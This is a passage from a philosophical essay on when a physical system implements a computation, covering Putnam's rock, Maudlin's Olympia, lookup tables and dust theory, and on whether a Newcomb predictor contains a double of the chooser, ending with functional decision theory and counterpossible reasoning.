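You can encode any list of components as a single number, such as by using the components as exponents of successive primes. The list [1, 2, 1] becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. This encoding turns a combinatorial automaton into an ordinary one with unstructured states, so Putnam's construction applies to it again. Blocking the construction therefore depends on the rule that components need separate physical parts. But real machines can store different components in the same place. Radio signals at different frequencies share the same space, and an ordinary computer can move data around its memory without affecting the computation.

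Sprevak argues that separate regions aren't sufficient either. By Putnam's argument, each of several adjoining regions of a rock runs any automaton you like, and you can treat whatever crosses their borders as the inputs and outputs that connect them. The rock as a whole then runs a combinatorial automaton. This seems right for a single run. Sprevak adds that it is "not hard" to make the transitions hold counterfactually, but he doesn't explain how the regions would avoid the explosive growth that Chalmers calculated. Until someone explains this, his case that regions are unnecessary is stronger than his case that they are insufficient.

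Sprevak's other two objections are less of a threat to the claim that rocks and predictors differ. One is that combinatorial automata can't express every way of computing. A Turing machine keeps its control unit separate from the data on its tape, and to get from square 1 to square 15,000 it has to pass every square in between. A combinatorial automaton has one long list of components, any of which can affect any other in a single step. Labels could mark the missing distinctions, but each type of machine would need different labels, and some models in cognitive science use continuous quantities and have no discrete steps. If Maria's brain works like that, a perfect match with a combinatorial automaton might still omit something about how she decides. The other objection concerns the nature of the matching relation itself. It seems to commit us to the existence of mathematical objects, and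 if it depended on minds, it couldn't help to explain them. Sprevak acknowledges that this worry arises for other subjects too.

Research on artificial neural networks has recently revived the dispute. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define implementation by what happens when someone intervenes in a system. If forcing one of the algorithm's variables to take a certain value changes the algorithm's output, the matching operation on the physical system must have the matching effect. This test is much more demanding than matching an algorithm's steps to the states a rock passes through in seven minutes. Even so, they report a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues showing that nearly every network passes the test for every algorithm if there is no limit on how you may redescribe the network's internal variables. The theorem assumes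 that the network gives the right answers, is large enough to hold the algorithm and loses almost no information between layers.

In practice, even researchers who knew that such redescriptions existed had great difficulty finding them. Reasonable redescriptions can be simple. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Rotating the coordinates used to describe its internal activity was enough to reveal the expected algorithm, which compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. They would count even the contorted cases as implementation, but think that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. That standard is sensible for explaining a network but harder to apply to whether Maria has a double, because how good an explanation is depends partly on who needs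 it and what for, and whether somebody exists presumably doesn't.

### Two computations in one machine

Suppose that Chalmers can solve the problem of parts. A well-behaved machine might still run more than one complicated computation at the same time. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, shows how to build one from electronic gates that respond to three ranges of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). His first gate gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if both are low, and a middle output otherwise. What it computes depends on where you draw the line between 0 and 1:

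| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In the third column the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. In the last column it computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Every row is causally reliable, and neither reading depends on an odd collection of scattered states. Shagrir has a second gate that computes AND on both readings. A chain of four gates that alternates the two kinds can compute AND four times on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He argues that larger machines built like this could run two different automata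 of equal complexity at once. If running either automaton is enough for a mind, the machine has two minds.

Chalmers accepts that one physical system can support more than one mind. A powerful computer could run two AI programs at once, so he suggests that a mind belongs to a system together with one of the automata it runs. By the same reasoning, a person who works through another mind's program by hand supports a second mind besides her own. This supports the idea that a predictor's mind could contain a twin of the agent it predicts, which Putnam's original theory seemed to rule out.

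Shagrir finds the result much more troubling, because it implies that your brain could contain a second mind that is deluded about its surroundings and has no effect on what you do. His machine could even run two copies of the same mind, one experiencing a red ball and the other a blue one. A predictor with such hardware could run Maria's deliberation on one reading of its voltages and a different deliberation on the other. If only the first reading controls what goes into the box, the second chooser affects nothing, but computational sufficiency implies that she exists too.

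One way to exclude her is to define the inputs and outputs in physical terms, for example as movements of an arm. Shagrir objects that a robot with metal arms could then never share a computation with a human being. Nor could a simulated Maria, who has no arms. Scheutz proposes choosing a physical theory first, such as circuit theory, and allowing only the groupings of states that it recognises. This doesn't rule out Shagrir's gates, since circuit theory recognises voltages. Shagrir also points out that an engineer can choose a theory to suit her purposes, but an explanation of minds can't appeal to anyone's purposes without being circular.

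### Other tests and what they cost

Mechanistic accounts do appeal to purposes. *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically* (2012) summarises Gualtiero Piccinini's view that a computer is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to rules that don't depend on what the vehicles are made of. In a discussion of *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, Piccinini adds that a function is a contribution to some goal of organisms, so an organism must be able to use the computation. The rock fails this test and a predictor built to make forecasts passes it. But an identical machine that formed by chance on a lifeless planet would compute nothing. If minds consist in computation, the machine would contain a Maria only if something outside it had a use for her. Shagrir observes that anyone who adds such outside conditions has given up computational sufficiency, though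 he notes that Piccinini wasn't trying to defend it.

Semantic accounts share Fodor's view that computation requires representation. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) develops an account of this kind, and Sprevak thinks that representation can settle which physical parts count as independent. Meaning can decide between rival readings. Schweizer describes a machine that manipulates 0s and 1s and computes "or" if 1 stands for true, but "and" if 0 does. William MacAskill has used a similar case, about calculators, against FDT. The difficulty is to say what gives the symbols their meaning. If they get it from people's interpretations, the account presupposes minds. If they get it from their connections with real objects, a simulated Maria whose inputs come from a simulated room may not be thinking about boxes and dollars.

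The newest of these tests is the robust mapping account, from Neal Anderson and Piccinini's 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*. They explain in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* that a system's physical states must carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the corresponding computational states do. The rock in the sun fails because its temperature reveals whether the present 1 is the first or the second, which the digit 1 alone doesn't. Kersten (2026), in a review of the book, reports that it rejects a construction like Chalmers's on the same grounds. The test seems to exclude Shagrir's double gate too, because you can infer from a low output that both inputs were 0, which you couldn't infer from an ordinary AND gate's output of 0.

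This single condition yields an impressive range of results, but it may be too strict. Suppose that the tally counter wired to the lamp starts at 00. From a total of 03, we can infer that someone has pressed the button at least three times, but from the state "Odd" we can infer only that the number of presses is odd. Strictly applied, the condition seems to imply that the counter doesn't run the odd-or-even automaton, although most people would say that it does. According to Anderson and Piccinini, passing the test also doesn't bring anyone into existence. They argue that consciousness most likely involves physical qualities as well as computation, an argument that Kersten finds slightly hasty.

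A different response to Putnam comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much work computations take. Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, compares the rock to the list 1, 2, 3 and so on. You can match each number to a step in the run of any computer program, but only if you have already run the program. All the computing happens in constructing the matching, and the rock contributes no more than the list does. But a matching much simpler than the computation is enough to show what a brain or a computer chip computes.

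Readers who commented on the post objected that the matching itself does nothing. On the simple mapping account, it only has to exist as a mathematical object, and nobody has to construct it, just as nobody has to draw up a table of your brain states before you can think. This is a good objection to the claim that the computing happens in the matching, but it is weaker against the idea that only simple matchings count. However, simplicity comes in degrees, with no obvious point at which a system begins to run the computation. Simplicity also depends on how you encode the physical states, and one commenter couldn't see how to choose an encoding without relying on what people find easy to read.

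### Accepting the rock

All of these tests try to stop the rock from computing. Schweizer lets it compute. He sets out the argument against computational theories of mind as follows, using a bucket of water and supposing that scientists have discovered which computation underlies human thought:

1. The bucket of water has no mind.
2. Running the right computation is fundamental to the human brain's having a mind.
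3. The bucket runs that computation too, by the simple mapping account.
4. Anything that runs that computation has a mind.

The third and fourth premises together imply that the bucket has a mind, which contradicts the first. Most defenders of computational theories reject the third premise and look for a stricter account of implementation. Schweizer rejects the fourth, computational sufficiency, which he thinks was never good science. Geologists have no simple condition that makes a mass of rock a tectonic plate, and biologists have none that makes a mass of cells a brain, so he sees no reason to expect one for minds. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also uses Putnam's argument against sufficiency, but concludes that computation is the wrong basis for consciousness. Schweizer thinks computation could still explain a great deal about the mind.

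Schweizer argues that an explanation should start with something that needs explaining. People hold conversations and make plans, and a computational description of the brain is valuable if it follows the real causal route from what they hear to what they say, and correctly predicts both their behaviour and their brain states. A bucket of water doesn't hold conversations or make plans. If someone points out that it also runs the computation, Schweizer answers, "Yes, and so what?" In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, Curtis-Trudel similarly argues that there can be principled reasons to prefer one computational description of a system even if many others are true of it.

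This removes the paradox and changes little in cognitive science, but it is a serious problem for anyone who believes in the double. On Schweizer's view, the fact that the predictor runs Maria's deliberation, however exactly, doesn't show that she exists inside it. He thinks that having a mind is a matter of degree and depends on many abilities, and he is willing to attribute a mind to an artificial system that has them. A predictor that could talk and plan as Maria does would be a serious candidate, but one whose only output is a full or an empty box does very little that we would need a mind to explain.

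## Recordings, idle parts and computations that are never run

Even if philosophers settled the dispute about rocks and agreed on how to match a machine's physical states to the steps of Maria's deliberation, they would still have to say how much must happen in the machine for it to be running that deliberation. Chalmers requires that the machine would also have responded correctly to other inputs. On a more lenient view, it only has to go through the right states once, as a recording does, and on the most lenient view nothing has to happen at all.

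### Maudlin's lazy machine

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asks how little a machine could do and still be conscious if computationalists are right. He starts with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine running a program that supposedly produces an experience such as a toothache. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each full (1) or empty (0). He then designs a lazier machine, Olympia, to reproduce one particular run:

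1. Note which troughs Klara visits during the run, and line them up in that order. If Klara returns to a trough, put another one at the later place and join the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
2. Replace Klara with an arm that moves along the line from left to right. As it passes, it fills or empties exactly the troughs that Klara filled or emptied.
3. Add a float to each trough and a spare copy of Klara for each step. A block of wood jams each copy's gears in the state that Klara had reached by that step. If the water is not at the level it had in the original run, the float moves and a chain pulls out the block. The spare copy then takes over and the arm stops.

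The arm alone computes nothing of interest, because it makes the same movements whatever is in the troughs. The complete machine runs Klara's program, since for any tape it would do what Klara would do. But when Olympia repeats the original run, no float rises or falls and every copy of Klara stays motionless, so the physical activity would be the same without the copies.

Maudlin uses Olympia to show that three theses can't all be true:

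- Sufficiency: anything that runs the right program on the right data has the experience while it does so.
- Necessity: nothing has the experience unless it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.
- Supervenience: what a system experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity in that period.

Sufficiency implies that Olympia has a toothache, and necessity implies that the arm alone doesn't. But their activity is the same, so supervenience implies that either both have a toothache or neither does.

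Small changes to the machine make the conflict clearer. Suppose someone hung a thin strip of metal between the motionless gears of each spare copy, without touching the gears. The copies could no longer take over, so Olympia would no longer run the program, and the toothache would have to disappear. The toothache would also have to stop if the chains slowly rusted until they were too weak to pull out a block, even though nothing that moves during the run had changed.

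Maudlin's argument doesn't rely on the feeling that water and wood can't be conscious. He finds it no easier to understand how electrical impulses in neurons produce a toothache. *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* points out that he doesn't need Putnam's claim about rocks either. Olympia would have behaved correctly on other tapes, so it meets the requirement that the rock failed.

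### Which thesis to give up

Computationalists can't easily abandon sufficiency, and if they abandon necessity, the arm might have a toothache without computing anything. So most of the argument is about supervenience. One defence is that the two machines' activities differ, because what a process would have done in other circumstances is part of what the process is. Maudlin compares this to removing a pin from a pinball table when the ball never comes near it. The removal affects only where other balls would have gone. The actual ball follows the same path, and a physicist would explain that path in the same way.

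The pinball table shows that activity can stay the same while the possibilities change, but the argument assumes, without showing, that only activity matters to experience. A contributor to an online discussion headed *Re: Implementation* rejects that assumption, arguing that a physical process computes only to the extent that its outputs depend on its inputs. On this view, the spare copies are working parts of Olympia that aren't needed, like the airbags in a car that doesn't crash.

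Maudlin thinks this reply has very implausible consequences. If a future brain scanner recorded every neuron's firing during two periods and the records matched exactly, scientists would conclude that the person had the same experience twice. A computationalist would first have to check whether anyone had cut a synapse in between, even one that carried no signal in either period. The computationalist could answer that cutting one unused synapse leaves nearly all of the brain's other capacities intact, whereas the metal strips disable all of Olympia's, but this doesn't explain how an unused capacity can affect an experience such as a toothache.

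In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with an actual computation, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible. An algorithm covers every input, while a computation starts from one input and ends at one output. Someone could use this distinction to argue that only the actual computation matters to experience, so the spare copies are irrelevant, but they would then need a new reason to deny that the arm is computing.

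Chalmers's suggestion that the same kind of mechanism should lie behind every transition might also exclude Olympia, which uses an arm for one run and clockwork for all the others. But the problem would return with Klara if some of its gears stay still during a run, because we could jam those gears and would then have to ask whether the toothache still occurs.

The answer may depend on which mental property we mean. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and intelligence may likewise consist partly in what someone would do. Maudlin grants that this is more plausible for intelligence than for toothaches, but he thinks the idle parts are still a problem. Inserting the metal strips would make Olympia solve a problem stupidly that it would otherwise have solved intelligently, even though its movements would be the same. This is odd but tolerable if "intelligently" describes how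 the machine would cope with other problems. So idle parts could help determine whether a predictor runs Maria's decision procedure without determining whether anyone inside it is having an experience.

Maudlin's conclusion allows for a double in the predictor. He grants that a brain of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, and that running a certain program may be necessary for consciousness. But he also requires that the system's physical activity directly support the relations that make up the program. A predictor could meet that condition if it simulated Maria's brain with parts that really acted on one another.

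### Bishop's pixies

Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, uses a similar idea to revive Putnam's argument about the rock. He argues that, over a finite time, any open physical system (one that outside forces affect) goes through the states that a program would go through on one particular input. He doesn't try to show that a rock runs a whole program.

He illustrates this with a machine of Turing's, a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake. From each position, the wheel can move to the next or stay. But if the brake is off throughout, only one path is possible, and over seven states the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. A counter that ticks from 1 to 7 can match this run if we group its states in the same way as we grouped those of Putnam's rock to match a traffic light.

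Bishop then replaces the wheel with a robot whose program supposedly gives it experiences. Once we know everything its sensors received, its run is also a single sequence of states, which a counter or a rock can match. If going through those states is enough for the robot's experiences, the rock has the same experiences, and there are conscious "pixies" everywhere. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes that computation alone can't produce experience.

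Bishop reports that Chalmers, in conversations in 2000 and 2001, answered that the rock lacks the robot's other possible paths. Bishop responds by imagining an engineer who removes those paths from the robot while it is watching basketball players in bright red uniforms. Wherever the program's next state depends on the input, the engineer deletes an alternative that the robot won't use, until the program is a fixed sequence. If the robot saw red at the start but sees nothing at the end, its experience must have faded or suddenly vanished, although the engineer removed only instructions that the robot was never going to carry out. Bishop thinks that such instructions could affect experience only by some non-physical influence.

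Chalmers objected that the final robot no longer responds to its input and acts like clockwork. Bishop compares it to a robot with a damaged camera, whose image memory is stuck on red. The damaged robot will report red whatever is in front of it, but its program hasn't changed, so it presumably still experiences red, much as a person might hallucinate red.

The comparison fails because the damaged robot's program would still react differently if someone changed the stored image, whereas the program with the deletions would not. Even if a mind can do without a connection to the world, it may still need the ability to react to its own data. Bishop's deletions do raise again Maudlin's question of why unused alternatives should matter to what anyone feels. But they don't support the conclusion of *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) that no functional account could explain experience.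 A functionalist can agree with Maudlin that the right parts must actively affect one another, and still deny that the rock has experiences because its parts don't affect one another in the right pattern.

### A predictor with a recording

Suppose Maria faced the same two boxes last week, and the predictor recorded the firing of every neuron in her brain. This week it plays the recording, sees that it ends with her taking one box, and puts in the million. If Maria tends to choose consistently, this could predict her choice very accurately.

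On Chalmers's account, the playback doesn't run Maria's procedure, because it would continue unchanged if the boxes held different amounts. The predictor could add machinery like Olympia's, ready to take over if anything were different. The predictor might then count as running the procedure, unless we insist on a uniform mechanism. But if Maudlin is right about experience, adding idle parts can't create a second Maria. Anyone who thinks the improved predictor contains a second Maria must therefore say either that the plain recording contains her too, or that adding idle parts can create her.

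Even if the playback produced experiences, this week's Maria could tell that they weren't hers, because she remembers playing last week and the person in the recording, if there is one, has no such memory. A recording of a past choice gives her reason to doubt who she is only if her present situation, including her memories, matches the recorded one.

### A predictor with a table

A predictor could also look up Maria's choice in a table. Block describes the most famous machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. These might be the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line. It would converse like a person, but Block says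 that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that a lookup table for an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. Newcomb's predictor could use a much smaller table, with one row for each situation that Maria might face and either "one box" or "two boxes" in each row. If the predictor knows which amounts of money it will offer, the table might fit in a notebook.

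Filling in a row may have repeated Maria's reasoning, even though looking it up doesn't. Block compares his machine to a two-way radio, which produces sensible remarks only because there is a person at the other end. The difference is that his programmers did their thinking before the conversation started. McDermott argues that this difference doesn't matter. He imagines actors who work out Aunt Bertha's replies one remark ahead of the conversation, then two, then three. The other person is still talking to the actors at every step, so the finished table is just a transmission line with a long delay.

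In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers a lookup table computed from a complete description of someone's brain. Computing the entries would create enormous numbers of people, most of them driven mad by nonsensical inputs. The table would be like a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because someone conscious is on the line. Yudkowsky thinks a table produced by chance would not be conscious. Block likewise says his machine would be no more intelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, because its way of finding answers would be just as simple.

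McDermott disagrees with Block about the finished table. Any program that runs for a limited time passes through a limited number of states, so a programmer could in principle turn a working model of Aunt Bertha's mind into a table by automatic steps, much as programmers speed up a program by storing answers in advance. If the model had beliefs, McDermott sees no reason to deny them to the table. He deliberately leaves conscious experience out of this argument. However, the programmer must find each answer before storing it, and the obvious way to do that is to run the calculation. The model's thinking might therefore have taken place while the programmer was making the table.

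For Maria, the important question is how the predictor filled the row that describes her situation:

| Source of the entry | Did anything run Maria's procedure? |
|---|---|
| Choices of people of her age and education | Only if some of them reasoned as she does |
| Maria's answer when the predictor asked her last month | Yes, Maria herself, last month |
| A simulation of Maria in that situation | Yes, the simulation, until it reached a choice |
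| Random digits that happened to be right | No |

If the predictor used a simulation, any double existed while it was preparing the table, not while it was looking up the answer. A careful predictor might prepare many rows that it never uses. Maria could then be a double facing boxes with $1,000 and $1,000,000 that the original Maria will never see.

Block would question even the row about the simulation. He considers a computer that applies a theory of your psychology or your neurons to work out what you would say. To make us doubt that it thinks, he replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing how your mind works. When someone asks for your favourite philosopher, the tiny person works out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus", without understanding the question or the answer. Block thinks such a system arguably manipulates descriptions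 of your thoughts without thinking them. He accepts that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, but in his view that depends on whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among our mental states. So a predictor could derive Maria's choice from a theory of her without containing anything organised the way she is.

### Computations that nobody runs

Another way out of Maudlin's conflict is to deny that experience depends on physical activity. Bruno Marchal (2009), in a mailing list discussion, takes Olympia to show that consciousness isn't related to any physical activity. He concludes that physics must rest on a theory of consciousness, and that this theory must rest on arithmetic. In an exchange with Brent Meeker, Stathis Papaioannou points out that Maudlin's result fits other conclusions just as well, for example that a recording is enough for consciousness.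 Meeker adds that the argument assumes a classical world, whereas in a quantum world the alternatives always have some probability of happening. So Olympia makes Marchal's view possible for a computationalist but doesn't establish it.

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a simulated man named Paul Durham reaches the same view through an experiment. He counts to ten while a computer calculates the moments of his life in larger and larger jumps, then out of order, then on machines around the world. He notices nothing unusual. He concludes that his moments don't need a computer to put them in order, and that they could occur among any events, scattered like dust through space and time. The experiment supports this "dust theory" less than he thinks. To calculate his tenth moment before his ninth, the computer would normally have to work out the ninth anyway, and his smooth experience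 might belong to that earlier calculation.

The physicist Max Tegmark reaches a similar position from the mathematics of physics. According to his mathematical universe hypothesis, our universe is a mathematical structure, and every other mathematical structure exists in the same sense. Such a structure includes time, so no outside process has to run it. Tegmark has asked whether running a simulation of a universe on a computer would make that universe exist any more than it already does.

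In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), the physicist Markus Müller starts with observers instead of a universe. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and will be a computer later, and that those are all the facts. But the patient still wants to know what to expect. Nobody else could test the answer, because either way the simulated man would say that he had just woken up from his deathbed. Müller therefore asks what an observer should expect to experience next, instead of what is the case in the world.

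Müller's *Law without law* starts from a single postulate, that the chances of what an observer will see next depend only on the observer's present state and are given by universal induction. In its standard form, universal induction gives a string of data x the weight M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x. The chance that y comes next is M(xy) / M(x). A program of 100 bits counts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much as one of 110 bits, so simple continuations tend to dominate. Müller proves that observers whose experiences follow this rule will see what looks like an external world with simple laws, although the theory doesn't assume one. He also concludes that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end the experiences of the people in it. A simulated Maria could therefore go on having experiences after the predictor had read off her choice and stopped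 the machine.

If every computation exists, whether or not anything runs it, then a Maria who sees two boxes and hesitates exists whether the predictor simulates her, consults a survey or is never built. Maria would therefore learn nothing about which Marias exist from finding out that the predictor ran a simulation. It would still be true that someone exists inside the predictor, but the same person would exist even if no predictor had ever run the computation.

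Maria also can't work out how likely she is to be a predictor's simulation by counting computations if there are infinitely many in which she is one and infinitely many in which she isn't. If we list the two kinds alternately, half of the Marias on the list are simulations. If we list two simulations for each Maria who isn't one, the proportion is two-thirds, even though both lists include every Maria. To get a probability, she needs a rule that makes some computations count for more than others.

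Müller's postulate assigns weights to what an observer will see next, not to where she is. To give the predictor a role again, someone could weight each Maria by the length of the shortest program that generates a world and then locates her in it. Running a simulation might then matter because it made one Maria easier to locate. But program lengths depend on the programming language. If translating between two languages takes 1,000 bits, a program's weight can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the claim that all computations exist doesn't by itself determine which language to use.

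Experience gives some reason to prefer weights that favour simple laws. Egan has said that our universe counts against the pure dust theory, because it is far more orderly than it needs to be to contain observers. If all arrangements were weighted equally, most Marias would have no reason to expect the boxes to stay where they were while they decided. The alternative is to let physics limit which computations exist. The bridge transform, for example, is an attempt to derive from a physical theory which computations the universe runs.

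## Comparing what the predictor does with what the agent does

Maria may be able to decide which boxes to take without knowing whether the predictor runs her decision procedure. Functional decision theory (FDT) requires only that the forecast depend on what her procedure would output. A predictor can meet this condition without running the procedure, let alone containing someone. But FDT's defenders have described the condition in several ways since 2009, and some of their descriptions suggest that there is a second Maria, which the theory doesn't require.

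### Changing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of dependence subjunctive. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one adds 6288 and 1048 and shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will show the same answer to the same sum, unless a cosmic ray disturbs a circuit or you misread a display. The systems need no common history. If aliens discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would show 7336 as well.

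Some matches are only coincidences. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so their colours are not subjunctively dependent. Ordinary causal dependence does count as subjunctive dependence. For example, if the Paris calculator had shown a different result, a scribe copying down its display would have written that result instead.

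FDT treats a choice as something that can occur in more than one place. Philosophers call the word "box" a type and each printed occurrence of it a token. A follower of CDT asks what would happen if she changed one token, the movement of her own hand. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if the type were different, so that her decision function had another output wherever anything depends on it. In the notation used earlier for EDT, the worth of an act a under FDT is

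Σ P(s | do(F = a)) · V(a, s)

where F is the output of the agent's decision function in her situation. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To use it, you draw a diagram of what depends on what, set one variable by hand, recalculate everything that depends on it, and leave the rest alone. CDT uses the same operation but sets the physical act instead of F.

If Maria follows FDT and the predictor is right 99% of the time, she reasons like this:

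1. One arrow in her diagram runs from F to her act, and another runs from F to the forecast, which determines what is in the opaque box.
2. She sets F to "one box". The probability that the box is full becomes 0.99, so she expects $990,000.
3. She sets F to "two boxes". The probability becomes 0.01, so she expects $11,000.
4. She takes one box.

If she had set her act instead, as CDT directs, the forecast would not have changed, because no arrow leads from her act to the forecast. Taking both boxes would then have had the higher expected payoff.

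FDT gives the same totals as EDT, but the two theories differ on the man in Nozick's story who gives up scholarship for baseball. His decision function doesn't influence which gene he inherited, so he would draw no arrow between them, and under FDT he can become a scholar.

### Representing a procedure and running it

Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence as holding between systems that compute the same function. But they grant that the "twin" in their predictor's mind is only a representation of the agent's function, so their definition, read strictly, excludes their main example. The diagram fits that example better, since an arrow from F to the forecast requires only that the forecast would have differed if F had. The representation could be a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they "maintain agnosticism" about the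 metaphysical status of computations.

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises functional decision theory (FDT) as choosing the output of one's decision algorithm that has the best effects "across all instances ...". If a representation of the algorithm isn't an instance of it, this summary also leaves out Newcomb's predictor.

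Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, drop the requirement of a copy more openly. In their main example, Death predicts which city you will be in tomorrow and goes there to collect you. He might look you up in an appointment book, knowing nothing about how you think. They argue that if you believe the book is reliable, then in your view its entry depends on what your procedure outputs. A few pages later they write that Death "effectively has a copy" of the agent in his mind, but they allow in a footnote that he might work some other way. The appointment book raises the same question as the predictor's lookup table, which is how its entries got there. If someone filled it in by reasoning about you, it is easy to see why an entry would have been different had you been going to choose differently, but this isn't easy to see if the entries were lucky guesses.

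Soares later used stronger language in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022), which describes a predictor that doesn't simulate the whole person but reasons accurately about what her decision algorithm will output, "thereby instantiating it in the relevant sense". If the relevant sense is whatever matters for choosing, this agrees with the earlier paper and only uses the word "instantiating" more loosely. It doesn't imply that the predictor runs the algorithm in Chalmers's sense.

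The coin that tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even shows why. If a string contains 1,000 1s, the method turns the coin over 1,000 times. Someone who knows that 1,000 is even can tell immediately that the coin will end heads up. She has reasoned accurately about the algorithm, but nothing in her head has changed state 1,000 times to match the coin. Similarly, a predictor could notice that one box has the higher expected value for any accuracy above 0.5005, and conclude that Maria will take one box, without calculating the $990,000 or the $11,000. Her choice and the forecast would still be linked, so FDT would still favour one box.

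No term in FDT's formula refers to anyone's experiences, and the arrow to the forecast could pass through a machine as simple as a thermostat. Even so, according to the critique *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), many defenders of FDT say you might be the predictor's simulation, in which case your taking one box leads to more money. That argument requires a simulated chooser who can't tell that she is simulated. It would also give a follower of CDT a reason to take one box, so it does little to support FDT over CDT.

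### Earlier versions of the theory

Gary Drescher made a similar argument in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. He later called his argument ad hoc and welcomed the more formal work that Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and others were doing online. He also proposed a "metacircular" decision theory. Yudkowsky's reply to him, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, describes the agent as a part of the universe that knows some facts about itself and selects the act from which it can infer the facts it most prefers.

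Yudkowsky had his own theory by then. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, boils it down to choosing as though you controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, put the same thought into code. In his updateless theory, the world is a program P that calls the agent's program S, and the agent looks for the output of S that makes P turn out best. Written in that style, Newcomb's problem might look like this:

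```
def P():
    forecast = Predict(S, "two boxes in front of you")
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    act = S("two boxes in front of you")
    return opaque if act == "one box" else opaque + 1000
```

S appears twice, once for the agent and once for the predictor. The code doesn't specify whether `Predict` runs S or only examines it, and the agent's best output is the same in either case. But the programmer must already have decided that S belongs in the line about the forecast. If `Predict` took Maria's nationality instead of S, the best output would be "two boxes". So the program records a judgement about what depends on her procedure, but it can't show whether that judgement is correct.

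### Supposing something impossible

If Maria's decision function yields "one box" in her situation, that is a mathematical necessity, just as 6288 plus 1048 is 7336. So when she sets F to "two boxes", she supposes something that could not be true. Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for a claim about what would follow from an impossibility.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks this supposition isn't useful. He tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 plus 1048 doesn't equal 7336. Since the laws of physics rely on mathematics, he ends up imagining a world with no atoms or electrons, and so with nothing of value in either box.

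Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises three more specific worries:

- In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption. By that standard, if F were "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million and would also contain a round square.
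- Maria presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while she supposes that F is "two boxes". But some of those axioms rule the supposition out, so her degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability.
- It is unclear how much she should hold fixed. If her function had a different output in this problem, would it also have different outputs in others? If it would, FDT could tell her to do something here because of the advantages of doing something else elsewhere.

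Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. This is a good answer while Maria is still working out her choice, but a weaker one once she knows she will take one box and wants to check what she would have got by taking two.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes two formal attempts to do better, one based on diagrams and another in which the agent searches for proofs. Abram Demski, a decision theorist who commented on MacAskill's critique, points to a model that uses the logic of what can be proved to define which acts are possible. An agent that is bound to do one thing can then still have several options to compare. But Yudkowsky and Soares themselves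 say that nobody yet knows how to discover from observation what subjunctively depends on what, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

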